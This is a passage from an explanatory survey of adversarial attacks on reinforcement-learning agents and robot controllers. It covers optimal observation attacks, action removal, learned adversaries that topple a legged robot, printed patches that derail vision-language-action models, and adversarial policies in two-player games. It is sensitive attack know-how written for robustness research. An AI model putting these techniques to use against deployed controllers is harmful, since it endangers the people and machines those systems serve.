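Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s,a,s′) is the reward for that transition. For each permitted observation ŝ, the sums give the victim's expected return if it acts on ŝ now and the attacker keeps choosing optimally afterwards. The attacker picks the observation with the lowest expected return.

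The equation resembles the Bellman optimality equation, but it takes a minimum over observations instead of a maximum over actions, and the policy stays fixed. The 2020 paper proves that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for the values converges to the true worst case.

### Why the attacker faces a reinforcement-learning problem

The attacker is also solving an MDP, because a frozen victim is part of the environment from the attacker's side. The attacker presents an observation, the victim responds according to its fixed policy, and the world moves to a new state. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's.

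| | Victim's problem | Attacker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | true state s | true state s |
| Choice | action a | observation ŝ from B(s) |
| Reward | r | −r |
| Probability of reaching s′ | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | $\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$ |

This works because π doesn't change. If the victim were still learning, the probabilities in the attacker's column would shift. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes this difficulty for developers who train an agent and its attacker together, but an attacker targeting a frozen policy doesn't face it.

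Known results about MDPs now apply to attacks. In particular, some optimal attack always shows the victim the same observation in the same true state, so the attacker needs no memory of earlier steps and gains nothing by acting at random. This assumes that the attacker can observe the true state and that the victim has no memory. If the victim has memory, the state must include its contents.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to attackers who can also alter the true state, the victim's action or its reward. It divides each time step into four moments, one for each kind of alteration, and combines them into a "meta-MDP". The meta-MDP's discount factor is $\gamma^{1/4}$, so four moments discount as much as one ordinary step. An attacker can compute the optimal attack if they know the environment and the policy, or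 learn it by interacting with both if they know neither.

McMahan and colleagues also prove that the computation takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This helps the attacker when the problem is small, but not much with an Atari game, because the size includes the number of possible screens.

The attacker can pursue goals other than a low return for the victim by changing only the reward in its MDP. McMahan and colleagues' attacker, for example, can earn a point each time the victim takes the action that a target policy would take. *RAT* (2024) uses the same reduction for attacks that aim at a chosen behaviour, with a reward that reflects human preferences about what the victim should do.

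### The two-state example, attacked

Suppose an attacker can make the victim take any action in the toy MDP. We can find the worst case by working backwards, just as we found the best policy. In T the attacker chooses BAD, so the value of T falls from 5 to −20. In S, STOP gives 10, QUIT gives 0, and ON gives 2 − 20 = −18, so the strongest attack forces ON and then BAD.

An attacker who minimises the immediate reward would force QUIT, which gives 0, rather than ON, which gives 2, or STOP, which gives 10. The episode then ends with a return of 0.

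Knowing the victim's Q-values isn't enough to solve the problem. ON has a Q-value of 7, so QUIT still looks like the worst action, which is why Pattanaik and colleagues' attack targets it. But that 7 includes the 5 points for playing GOOD in T, on the assumption that nobody will interfere again. To see that ON is worse, the attacker needs the values from the worst-case equation, which account for its own later moves.

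Planning pays here only because the attacker can intervene twice. If only one intervention were possible, forcing ON would be a mistake, since the victim would go on to play GOOD and finish with 7. The same is true if no observation in B(T) makes the victim choose BAD. (A limit on the number of interventions fits into the attacker's MDP if the state also records how many are left.)

Attacks planned over a whole episode can work even when the victim has no neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an optimal policy for a small grid with one goal and several traps, and stored it as a plain table. The attacker could make the agent believe it was in a neighbouring square. That was enough to keep the agent away from the goal and make it step into a trap repeatedly.

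A policy can therefore be vulnerable even when its network has no fault. Adversarial images exploit the way a network processes its input, but the grid agent processed its input perfectly and still failed, because its policy depended on accurate information about its position. In another small example, from the 2020 paper, an attacker who misreports the state reduces the optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random loses no reward because it ignores its observations.

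### Learning the attack from start to finish

The 2020 paper defined the strongest attacker but gave no practical way to find it in a large problem. A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues provided one by training the attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning, a method later papers call SA-RL.

The attacker is a second neural network. At each step it receives the true state and outputs a change to every number in the observation. The program trims these changes to the budget, applies them, and passes the altered observation to the victim, which then acts. The attacker receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. After each batch of experience, PPO updates the attacker's network, while the victim's stays the same.

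SA-RL doesn't use the victim's gradients or weights, so grey-box access is enough. But the attacker must observe the true state and the rewards, feed altered observations to the victim, and train over many episodes. In practice, the attacker needs a copy of the victim and a simulator.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested SA-RL on PPO policies for four simulated robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward, the unattacked policy averaged 5,687. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, reduced this to 268, and the robot more or less stopped. SA-RL reduced it to −872 by making the robot move backwards, which takes a coordinated sequence of actions rather than just the run of bad actions that is enough to stop it.

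The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attacker. The theory guarantees that an optimal attack exists, but not that a neural network will find it. The reported attacker was the most damaging of many trained with different settings. A defender should therefore read −872 as a result that some attacker can achieve, though a better attacker may exist.

### Picking an action first, then an observation

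SA-RL is hard to use on images. On an Atari game, it must choose 28,224 numbers at every step and learn by trial and error which patterns affect the victim at all.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, start from the observation that the pattern matters only through the action it produces. If an attacker replaces each state s with an observation h(s), the victim behaves exactly as if it had a different policy:

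$\pi_h(a|s) = \pi(a|h(s))$

An evasion attack leaves the victim's parameters unchanged but has the same effect as replacing its policy with another. The attack budget determines which policies the attacker can induce, and the strongest attack induces the one with the lowest value. Searching for this policy involves far fewer variables than searching directly for perturbations to the observations. An Atari policy, for example, chooses among at most 18 actions, so the attacker chooses at most 18 probabilities at each state.

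Sun and colleagues' method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), has two components. The director is a learned policy that takes the true state as input and chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. The actor, which is not learned, then searches for an observation within the budget that causes this change. It does so by solving an optimisation problem at each step using the victim's network, much as the gradient attacks in the previous section do.

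The director's output depends on the victim's policy. If the victim always takes its most probable action, the director outputs the action the victim should be made to take. If the victim samples from its action probabilities, the director outputs a direction in which to shift them, which is a list of numbers that add up to zero and indicate which actions should become more likely and which less. For continuous actions, the director outputs a target action, such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible. In each case the director's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, as in SA-RL, so the director learns to plan ahead.

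In the toy MDP, the director would learn to target ON in S and BAD in T. The actor would have to find images that make the victim take those actions.

For victims that act at random, the director only needs to choose a direction, because the actor can always push to the limit. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack always pushes the victim's action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. Intuitively, as the attacker moves the probabilities in one state along a straight line, the victim's value only rises, only falls, or stays level, so its lowest point is at one end of the line.

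The best possible director, together with an actor that solves its problem exactly, provably gives the strongest possible attack. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, because the director is a neural network trained for a limited time and the actor solves its problem only approximately.

### What PA-AD achieved

In work from 2021–22, Sun and colleagues attacked DQN policies in seven Atari games and actor-critic policies in six, and averaged each score over 1,000 episodes. On Pong, with a budget of only 0.0002 per pixel, PA-AD lowered a DQN's score from 21 to −21, the worst possible. Huang and colleagues' attack, which only tries to prevent the best action at each step, lowered it to −10 with the same budget. Random noise had no effect. In Road Runner, PA-AD lowered the score from about 46,000 to 0.

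With the same number of training steps, SA-RL left the Pong score at 20 and did little better than random noise in the other Atari games. More training might have helped, so these results are evidence about SA-RL's efficiency, not its full potential.

The Pong result doesn't isolate the benefit of planning, because PA-AD's actor also aims for a specific action, whereas the single-step attack only pushes the policy away from its best action. The perturbation budget is also about a twentieth of the step between adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image, so the attack has the same practical limitation as Huang and colleagues' smallest perturbations.

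PA-AD's lead was sometimes small. Against the actor-critic policy on Pong, it lowered the policy's score to −13, while a single-step attack with a better optimiser lowered it to −11, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

The comparison on simulated robots is more informative because it includes Robust Sarsa and a working version of SA-RL. The victims are PPO policies, and the figures are average returns over 50 episodes. The budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two.

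| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

On Ant, random noise within the budget left the return at 5,261, but PA-AD reduced it to −2,580. Someone who tested this policy only with noisy sensors would have thought it very robust.

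Both planning attackers did more damage than Robust Sarsa on all four robots. Robust Sarsa uses long-run values, but these assume that nobody attacks the victim later. The same difference accounts for the gap between 0 and −18 in the toy MDP, although here too the attacks differ in other ways.

PA-AD gained most over SA-RL on Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers, while SA-RL did better on HalfCheetah, whose observations contain only 17. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that the split helps most when observations are large. SA-RL also needs less access, since PA-AD's actor requires the victim's network. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker could run PA-AD on a substitute network and rely on the attack transferring to the victim, but they didn't test this.

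### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks still learn from the victim's lost reward, but try to make the attacker faster, easier to train or less dependent on access. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the director and actor with the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), which uses the type of network behind large language models. The AAT receives the recent states, the victim's actions and its own earlier perturbations, and produces the next perturbation directly. It looks back over periods of 5, 10 and 20 steps at once to pick up both quick changes and slower trends.

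AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks. Copying these would make it only as good as the attacks it had seen, so He and colleagues also estimate each perturbation's advantage A, a measure of how much more damage it does than the attacker could otherwise expect in that situation. Large estimates are often wrong, so they replace A with

$\tilde A = \dfrac{A}{1+\lambda |A|}$

which stays close to A when A is small but can never exceed 1/λ. During an attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match. This allows AAT to combine the best parts of many mediocre recordings.

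He and colleagues tested AAT on Breakout against four policies that scored between 356 and 427 without an attack. In the white-box setting, AAT cut their scores to between 6 and 8. An earlier learned attack, TSGE, did equally well against the DQN policy, but the best rival attack against the PPO policy cut its score only to 34. In the black-box setting, where every attacker had to train on a substitute policy, AAT cut scores to between 20 and 28, compared with 41 to 48 for the best rival. He and colleagues report an overall advantage of about 3% over earlier learned attacks, which is much smaller than the Breakout results suggest.

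In tests on Pong policies with three kinds of defence, AAT did the most damage in eight of the twelve combinations of defence and training algorithm, and it lowered the score of a DQN with adversarial training from 18 to −10. PA-AD or another learned attack did the most damage in the other four. In a football simulation, the gradient attacks tended to make the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass it to an opponent.

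AAT's improvement in speed is clearer. It took 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation on Pong, compared with 5.3 for FGSM in the same test, because it doesn't compute a gradient during the attack.

He and colleagues attribute AAT's strength to its use of history, and say PA-AD is weaker because it considers only the current state. In theory, though, an attacker who can observe the full state gains nothing from remembering earlier perturbations when the policy is frozen and has no memory, because a strongest attack can be chosen from the current state alone. History may still help AAT find strong attacks, by making them easier to learn or by supplying information missing from four frames of a game, but that would not make AAT a stronger kind of attack.

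In the white-box setting on Breakout, He and colleagues found that PA-AD did less damage than FGSM to all four policies. Sun and colleagues, who invented PA-AD, had found it clearly stronger than the same kind of single-step attack on the same game. The two studies used different victims and budgets. A learned attack also depends heavily on how well it is trained, so a weak result for a rival's method may only mean that its inventors would have trained it better.

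AAT also depends on its recordings, so the attacker needs a reasonably good attack to begin with. When He and colleagues trained it on recordings of attacks that had cut the victim's reward by more than 80%, it reduced a DQN's Seaquest score from 2,385 to 360. Recordings of moderately successful attacks worked almost as well, reducing the score to 367. With recordings of random perturbations, the score only fell to 2,326.

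*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reduces the access an attacker needs before the attack. SA-RL requires practice runs against the victim, and PA-AD requires access to the victim's network. This attack requires only recordings of the task being done safely, which may come from a different controller. The attacker uses them to train a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints. At each step, the attacker reads the current observation, tests perturbations on these two models and sends the chosen one to the victim. The attacker never needs to send the victim test queries, so its operator would have no unusual practice runs to notice. The attacker still has to intercept and alter the data passing from the robot's sensors to its controller while the robot is running.

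## Attacks through actions, physics and physical objects

The attacks described so far alter data on its way from the sensors to the policy. An attacker who cannot access that data may still have access to the machine's actuators or surroundings. Such an attacker can change an action after the policy has chosen it, change the physics that determine what the action does, or place an object where the sensors will record it. Researchers often use "environment perturbation" for all three.

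### A changed world and a false report

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* sorts attacks by whether they alter the agent's observations or the environment's dynamics. If a car's policy chooses a steering angle α and the attacker makes the wheels turn by α + ε, the observation is accurate, but the car doesn't go where the policy steered it. The survey therefore counts action attacks as changes to the dynamics, though limited ones. An attacker can also alter the dynamics in ways that no steering command could, such as by changing the speed of the surrounding cars during a lane change.

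In robots, attacks on actions and attacks on physics are hard to separate. The training adversary in *Keep on Going* (2025) alters a humanoid's sensor data, actions, joint torques and joint-controller gains, which set how hard a joint pulls towards its target.

The standard model for altered dynamics is the robust MDP. It replaces the single transition distribution for each state and action with a set P(s,a) of distributions, from which the attacker may choose. For a frozen policy π, the worst-case value satisfies

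$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \min_{p \in P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]$

In the state-adversarial MDP, the attacker chooses false observations to minimise the policy's expected return, while the transition probabilities stay the same. In the attacks described here, the policy acts on the true state s, and the attacker minimises the return by changing what happens after the policy chooses an action.

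Suppose an attacker in the toy MDP can replace any action the agent chooses with a different one, with probability up to 0.2. In T, GOOD is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−20) = 0. In S, the worst replacement for STOP is QUIT, so STOP is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If the replacement probability is 1, the attacker controls every action and the return falls to −18.

An agent can often recover from a real change more easily than from a false report. In the small grid with traps, one-square errors in the reported position defeated the agent, but a real push of one square may cost it only a step or two, because it sees where it now stands and takes a new route. (The push does more harm if it lands the agent in a trap.)

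### A shove, a slippery floor and a printed patch

One way to classify a case is to ask whether the policy would still face a problem if it received the true position and speed of everything relevant to its task instead of its sensor readings. A shoved robot would still have to regain its balance, so a shove changes the dynamics.

A slippery floor is mainly a change to the dynamics too, since the same footstep moves the foot differently. But the robust MDP gives the attacker too much freedom here, because it lets them choose new dynamics at every time step, whereas an oiled floor stays slippery. The floor can also affect the observations. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, note that a legged robot's errors in estimating its own orientation tend to grow on slippery ground.

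A printed patch is harder to classify, because it is a real object that the camera records accurately, yet it works like a false observation. The patch doesn't obstruct the robot arm, so a policy that knew the true positions of the objects would have no reason to fail. The attacker is restricted to a single image, which the camera may see from changing angles. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect in simulation by using a patch that cannot collide with anything. An obstacle on a road, by contrast, changes both what the camera records and where the car can go.

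### Changing an action or removing it

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added perturbations to the actions of trained reinforcement-learning policies. Their attacker knows the victim's network and has a copy of its environment.

The simpler of their two attacks has a budget b for each step and uses a gradient to find the change that most lowers an estimate of the reward. For a PPO victim, the estimate is the probability that the policy assigns to the action. This is a weak proxy, since an unlikely action may be harmless. The look-ahead attack has a total budget B for a window of H steps. The attacker simulates the coming steps in the copy, divides the budget among them, applies the first perturbation and plans again with the remaining budget.

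On a PPO policy for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, an attack budget of 3 over five steps had a clear effect only with look-ahead, and did little when spread evenly at 0.6 per step. The advantage of look-ahead shrank as the budget grew. The look-ahead attacker spent most of its budget on vertical thrust, and in one episode the craft landed, took off again and hovered until the end, wasting fuel. The attacker's copy of the environment started from the same random seed as the real one, so its forecasts were better than a real attacker could expect. Wu and colleagues describe a later black-box attack, LcBT, which uses tree search to find harmful continuous actions.

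The attacker in *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) instead deletes a legal action from the victim's list before the victim chooses, always leaving at least one. In the toy MDP, an agent that has lost STOP chooses ON and still earns 7. If the attacker also removes GOOD in T, the frozen agent still chooses ON because its Q-values are based on GOOD being available, and it ends with −18.

Kujur's victims learned through self-play reinforcement learning. The main experiments use Leduc poker, a small two-round game, and larger versions with more card ranks. The figures are a DQN's average result per hand. The last column is the loss under learned removal divided by the loss under random removal.

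| Game | Victim's information states | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| Leduc-5 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| Leduc-10 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| Leduc-20 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

The learned attacker did more damage than random removal even when both affected the same number of information states. Kujur matched that number at about 65 in a separate test with a Q-learning victim in standard Leduc, where learned removal brought the result to −2.32 and random removal to −1.03. The damage depends on how often the victim reaches a situation and how much its best action is worth there compared with the alternative. In a grid game where the victim flees a pursuer, always removing "up" did no harm because the victim took another route, while learned removal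 lowered its reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

However, the victims kept learning while the attacker removed their actions, so these results don't isolate the test-time effect. Kujur reports one comparison that separates this effect from that of continued learning. A Q-learning victim in Leduc averaged +0.05 without an attack, −0.58 when removal began only after training, and −2.65 when it kept training under the attack. The test-time loss was therefore less than a quarter of the loss with continued learning. Kujur gives no figure for random removal in this setting, so the ratios in the table may not hold for a frozen policy.

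Learning made things worse in poker, which is odd because in the toy MDP, an agent that learned under the two removals would switch to QUIT and earn 0 instead of −18. A likely explanation is that the poker opponent also learned, and came to exploit a player with fewer options. But in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, freezing the opponent reduced the loss only from 0.98 to 0.84, so this may not fully explain the result.

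The attack also assumes that the attacker controls the environment well enough to see the victim's private card and edit its list of legal moves. An attacker with that much control could presumably also change the cards. In Leduc, hiding the private card from the attacker weakened the attack from −2.30 to −1.71, but the attack still did more damage than random removal (−0.98). This level of control is a more natural assumption in the other cases Kujur mentions, such as a platform that withdraws a software function or a fault that disables an actuator.

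Kujur also found that removing one of the victim's available actions was four times as damaging as replacing its chosen action, and attributes this to the victim losing the ability to choose. The comparison used Kuhn poker, where the victim has two actions, so removing one forces the other. An attacker who can replace any action can force it too. The best replacement attack should therefore do at least as much damage to a frozen policy as removal does, and the gap probably reflects how the two attackers and their victims learned.

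### Toppling a walking robot

Shi and colleagues attacked two reinforcement-learning controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kilograms. One is a simple controller that uses only the commands it receives and data about the robot's own body. The other, by Miki and coauthors, also uses scans of the terrain's height and helped a team win a robotics contest held underground.

The adversary was a second policy, trained with PPO in simulation. It received the same observations as the controller. Shi and colleagues penalised it for every step the robot stayed up and gave it small rewards for making the robot tilt, shake or overload its motors. They also penalised large weights in the adversary's network, because otherwise it learned to flip between extreme values, which real disturbances rarely do.

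In the first test, the blind controller walked forward on flat ground while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests, including constant pushes, random pushes and sudden impacts within the same limits, produced no falls in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary toppled the robot every time. It adjusts its pushes to the robot's posture at each moment, whereas the pushes in the standard tests don't depend on what the robot is doing.

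People did little better than the standard tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded. The quickest of them averaged 4 seconds, while an adversary with similar limits on what it could observe and how fast it could act took 1.4 seconds.

Against the stronger controller, the adversary had three means of attack:

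- pushing the feet with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram object
- falsifying the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees
- issuing walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. Only the pushes change the physics. The orientation error is a false observation, but a realistic one, since the robot's real estimates were sometimes off by almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor. The commands are true inputs that the robot is supposed to obey.

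No single type of attack toppled the robot under this controller, but any two combined did. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites this result as proof that attackers can exploit weak phases of a robot's stride. That claim goes beyond the experiment, which compared what the adversary could change but did not compare attacks at different points in the stride.

Shi and colleagues attacked the real robot only through the controller's inputs, using false orientations and commands, because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. The robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but not with errors of up to 2, just as in simulation. The evidence for attacks through forces comes from simulation.

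They then retrained the stronger controller, giving it a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of the usual random disturbances. A newly trained adversary could not topple the retrained controller in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The controller still followed its commands about as accurately as before.

Retraining the blind controller, by contrast, left it vulnerable. Shi and colleagues let the first adversary push sideways in only one direction and retrained the controller against it. When a new adversary could push in both directions, it toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes from the side that retraining had not covered. It is encouraging that one more search found no attack on the stronger controller, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness and that each run tends to settle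 on a single strategy.

The experiment also showed a problem with training an adversary on the victim's reward with the sign reversed, as many planned attacks do. An adversary trained that way made the robot walk badly but didn't topple it. A fall ends the episode and stops the penalties for bad walking, so the adversary gained more by letting them continue. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, whose rewards also cover comfort and efficiency. Its adversary is rewarded only for collisions.

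An attacker can also exploit terrain. In simulation, an adversary with access to the height scan turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase and then made it fall. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) treats the controller as a black box and searches for terrains that make it fail in different ways.

Such failures aren't unique to reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues also used false orientations and commands, within the same limits, to topple a simulated robot whose controller plans its movements from a hand-built physical model.

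### Printed patches in a robot's view

Recent patch attacks target vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most of these models, including OpenVLA and π0, learned by imitating the actions in recorded demonstrations, without a reward.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume an attacker who sees at most the first 40 frames of a task and must then leave one fixed patch in place. The attacker can query the model and use internal information, including its attention maps, which show how strongly it links each word to each part of the image. The attacker places the patch where attention is highest, then adjusts its colours to draw attention away from the objects in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply.

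For the physical trials, Wang and colleagues printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it facing the camera above a real robot arm running OpenVLA. The robot attempted each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. These drops are too large to be due to chance. But the trials didn't include an ordinary print of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the pattern and how much from having a strange object in view.

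Two other studies suggest that both matter. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture. It failed 79% to 100% with patches optimised to force a chosen action, depending on the attacker's access and the model used to make the patch. Liu and colleagues compared a random pattern with an optimised one on five policies, with 400 simulated trials for each figure below.

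| Policy | Success with no patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The first three are world action models, which also learn from demonstrations but predict how the scene will change as well as choosing actions. Liu and colleagues optimised the patch on FastWAM alone, to make the network's last internal values before the action differ as much as possible from normal. The same patch also worked on the other four policies, which they had not queried.

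The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. The figures above are for a patch beneath an object the robot had to handle. With the same patch at three other places on the table, FastWAM's success rate was between 73% and 86%. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch beneath the second one. The robots completed only 7 of 300 trials, but in 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore choose which part of a task to disrupt by moving the patch.

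Han and colleagues also tried a printed patch on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stop, but not a measure of how often the attack succeeds. The black-box version of their attack needs only the model's predicted actions, but uses about 200,000 queries to make one patch at the default setting. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a patch that disrupts the match between image and instruction and requires no knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot arm.

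It is unclear how well the results of these trials apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The attacks exploit the way a network turns an image into an action, and none of them uses a reward. Gradient attacks on Atari policies show that networks trained by reinforcement learning have the same kind of weakness, so printed patches would probably have some effect on a camera-based policy trained that way.

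However, the size of the effect could be quite different. A policy trained by imitation mostly sees situations that a competent demonstrator reached, so a small error can take it into an unfamiliar one. Reinforcement learning lets a policy practise recovering from its own mistakes, which might make it more resilient. Wang and colleagues' simulations include one mixed case, Hume, which combines imitation with a technique from reinforcement learning, estimating the value of candidate actions. With 30 frames to work from, their patch made Hume fail between 82% and 86% of the time, so estimating values did not protect it. A fairer test would take two copies of one model, fine-tune one with reinforcement learning, and attack each with a patch optimised for it.

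## Attacks through the behaviour of another agent

Someone who plays a game against a program, or drives near an autonomous car, can influence what it does without touching its sensors or actuators. Gleave and colleagues used this influence as an attack by training an agent to make a particular victim in the same environment fail, using only ordinary legal actions. They call the attacking agent's policy an adversarial policy. The attack needs no perturbation budget, because the rules of the game or the laws of physics already limit what the attacker can do.

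### From two players to one

Gleave and colleagues model the attack as a Markov game, which extends the MDP to two players. At each step the adversary α and the victim ν both act, and the probability of the next state, $T(s'|s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$, depends on both actions.

If the victim is frozen, the game reduces to an MDP for the attacker alone, as in the planned attacks on observations:

$T_\alpha(s'|s,a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu|s)\, T(s'|s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$

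Here the attacker chooses its own moves instead of altering the victim's inputs. Even an attacker who knows the rules of the game doesn't know the transition function $T_\alpha$, because it includes the victim's policy. The attacker therefore learns by playing against the victim many times.

### Exploiting a player without outplaying it

An opponent can also beat a policy by being better at the game, and few people would call that an attack. To tell the two apart, Wang and colleagues, whose 2023 work on Go applied the idea to a much stronger victim, look for non-transitivity. Strength is transitive if A beating B and B beating C means that A beats C, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. An adversarial policy creates a similar cycle in which it beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversarial policy. Wang and colleagues also track how much computing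 the attacker uses, because otherwise training a copy of the victim for longer would count as an attack.

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent wins against it than against perfect play. Suppose a frozen policy plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The best opponent always plays paper and wins 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round on average. Against perfect play, that opponent would average zero, so the policy's exploitability is 0.1.

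In large games, nobody can compute the best opponent against a policy exactly. Any opponent the attacker trains gives only a lower bound on how badly the policy can be beaten. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is little evidence that the policy is robust.

Developers often train game-playing policies through self-play, in which the learner plays against copies of itself. Each copy has an incentive to exploit the learner's weaknesses, but the learner discovers only the ones its copies happen to exploit. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has no exploitability, but real training stops well short of equilibrium.

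### Winning by lying on the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that Bansal and coauthors had trained through self-play to control simulated robots in two-player contests. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and another humanoid tries to block the runner. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and in Sumo each robot tries to stay standing longer than the other. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

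The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, for winning.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversary collapsed into a contorted position on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also won without standing up.

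Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost simply because they had never seen an opponent on the ground and anything unfamiliar would confuse them. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to make the victims lose. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity could explain more of the losses in that game.

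Sumo was harder for the attacker, because a robot that lies down loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one of three victims fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45%, less often than normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that the adversary won if the victim fell before any contact, which Bansal and coauthors had counted as a draw.

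The attack did worse still when the Sumo wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the adversary then controls only 15 of the numbers the victim observes, rather than 24. This explanation would fit with research on image classifiers, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### Blindfolding the victim

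The adversarial blocker might have won by getting in the runner's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blocker was still physically present, but the runner could no longer see what it was doing.

| Runner | Loses to normal blocker | Loses to adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
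| Does not see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

A runner that could not see its opponent did worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of the time against the adversary. The adversary's body was just as much of an obstacle in both cases, so it must have been winning through what the runner observed. The result also shows that the task was easy, since a runner that ignored the adversary could almost always get past it.

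An ideal reasoner never does worse in expectation by having more information, because it can ignore what doesn't help. The runner could not ignore the opponent's position. Its network had learned to respond to that position in ways that worked against normal blockers, and the adversary found positions for which those responses were disastrous. When Gleave and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity, they found that the adversary produced activity even less like that of normal play than the random opponent did.

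Further training helped the runner only against the adversary it trained on, which then beat it only about 10% of the time. A version retrained only against that adversary lost the ability to play against normal blockers. A version retrained against both the adversary and a normal blocker lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, somewhat more than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against both versions, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had before the retraining.

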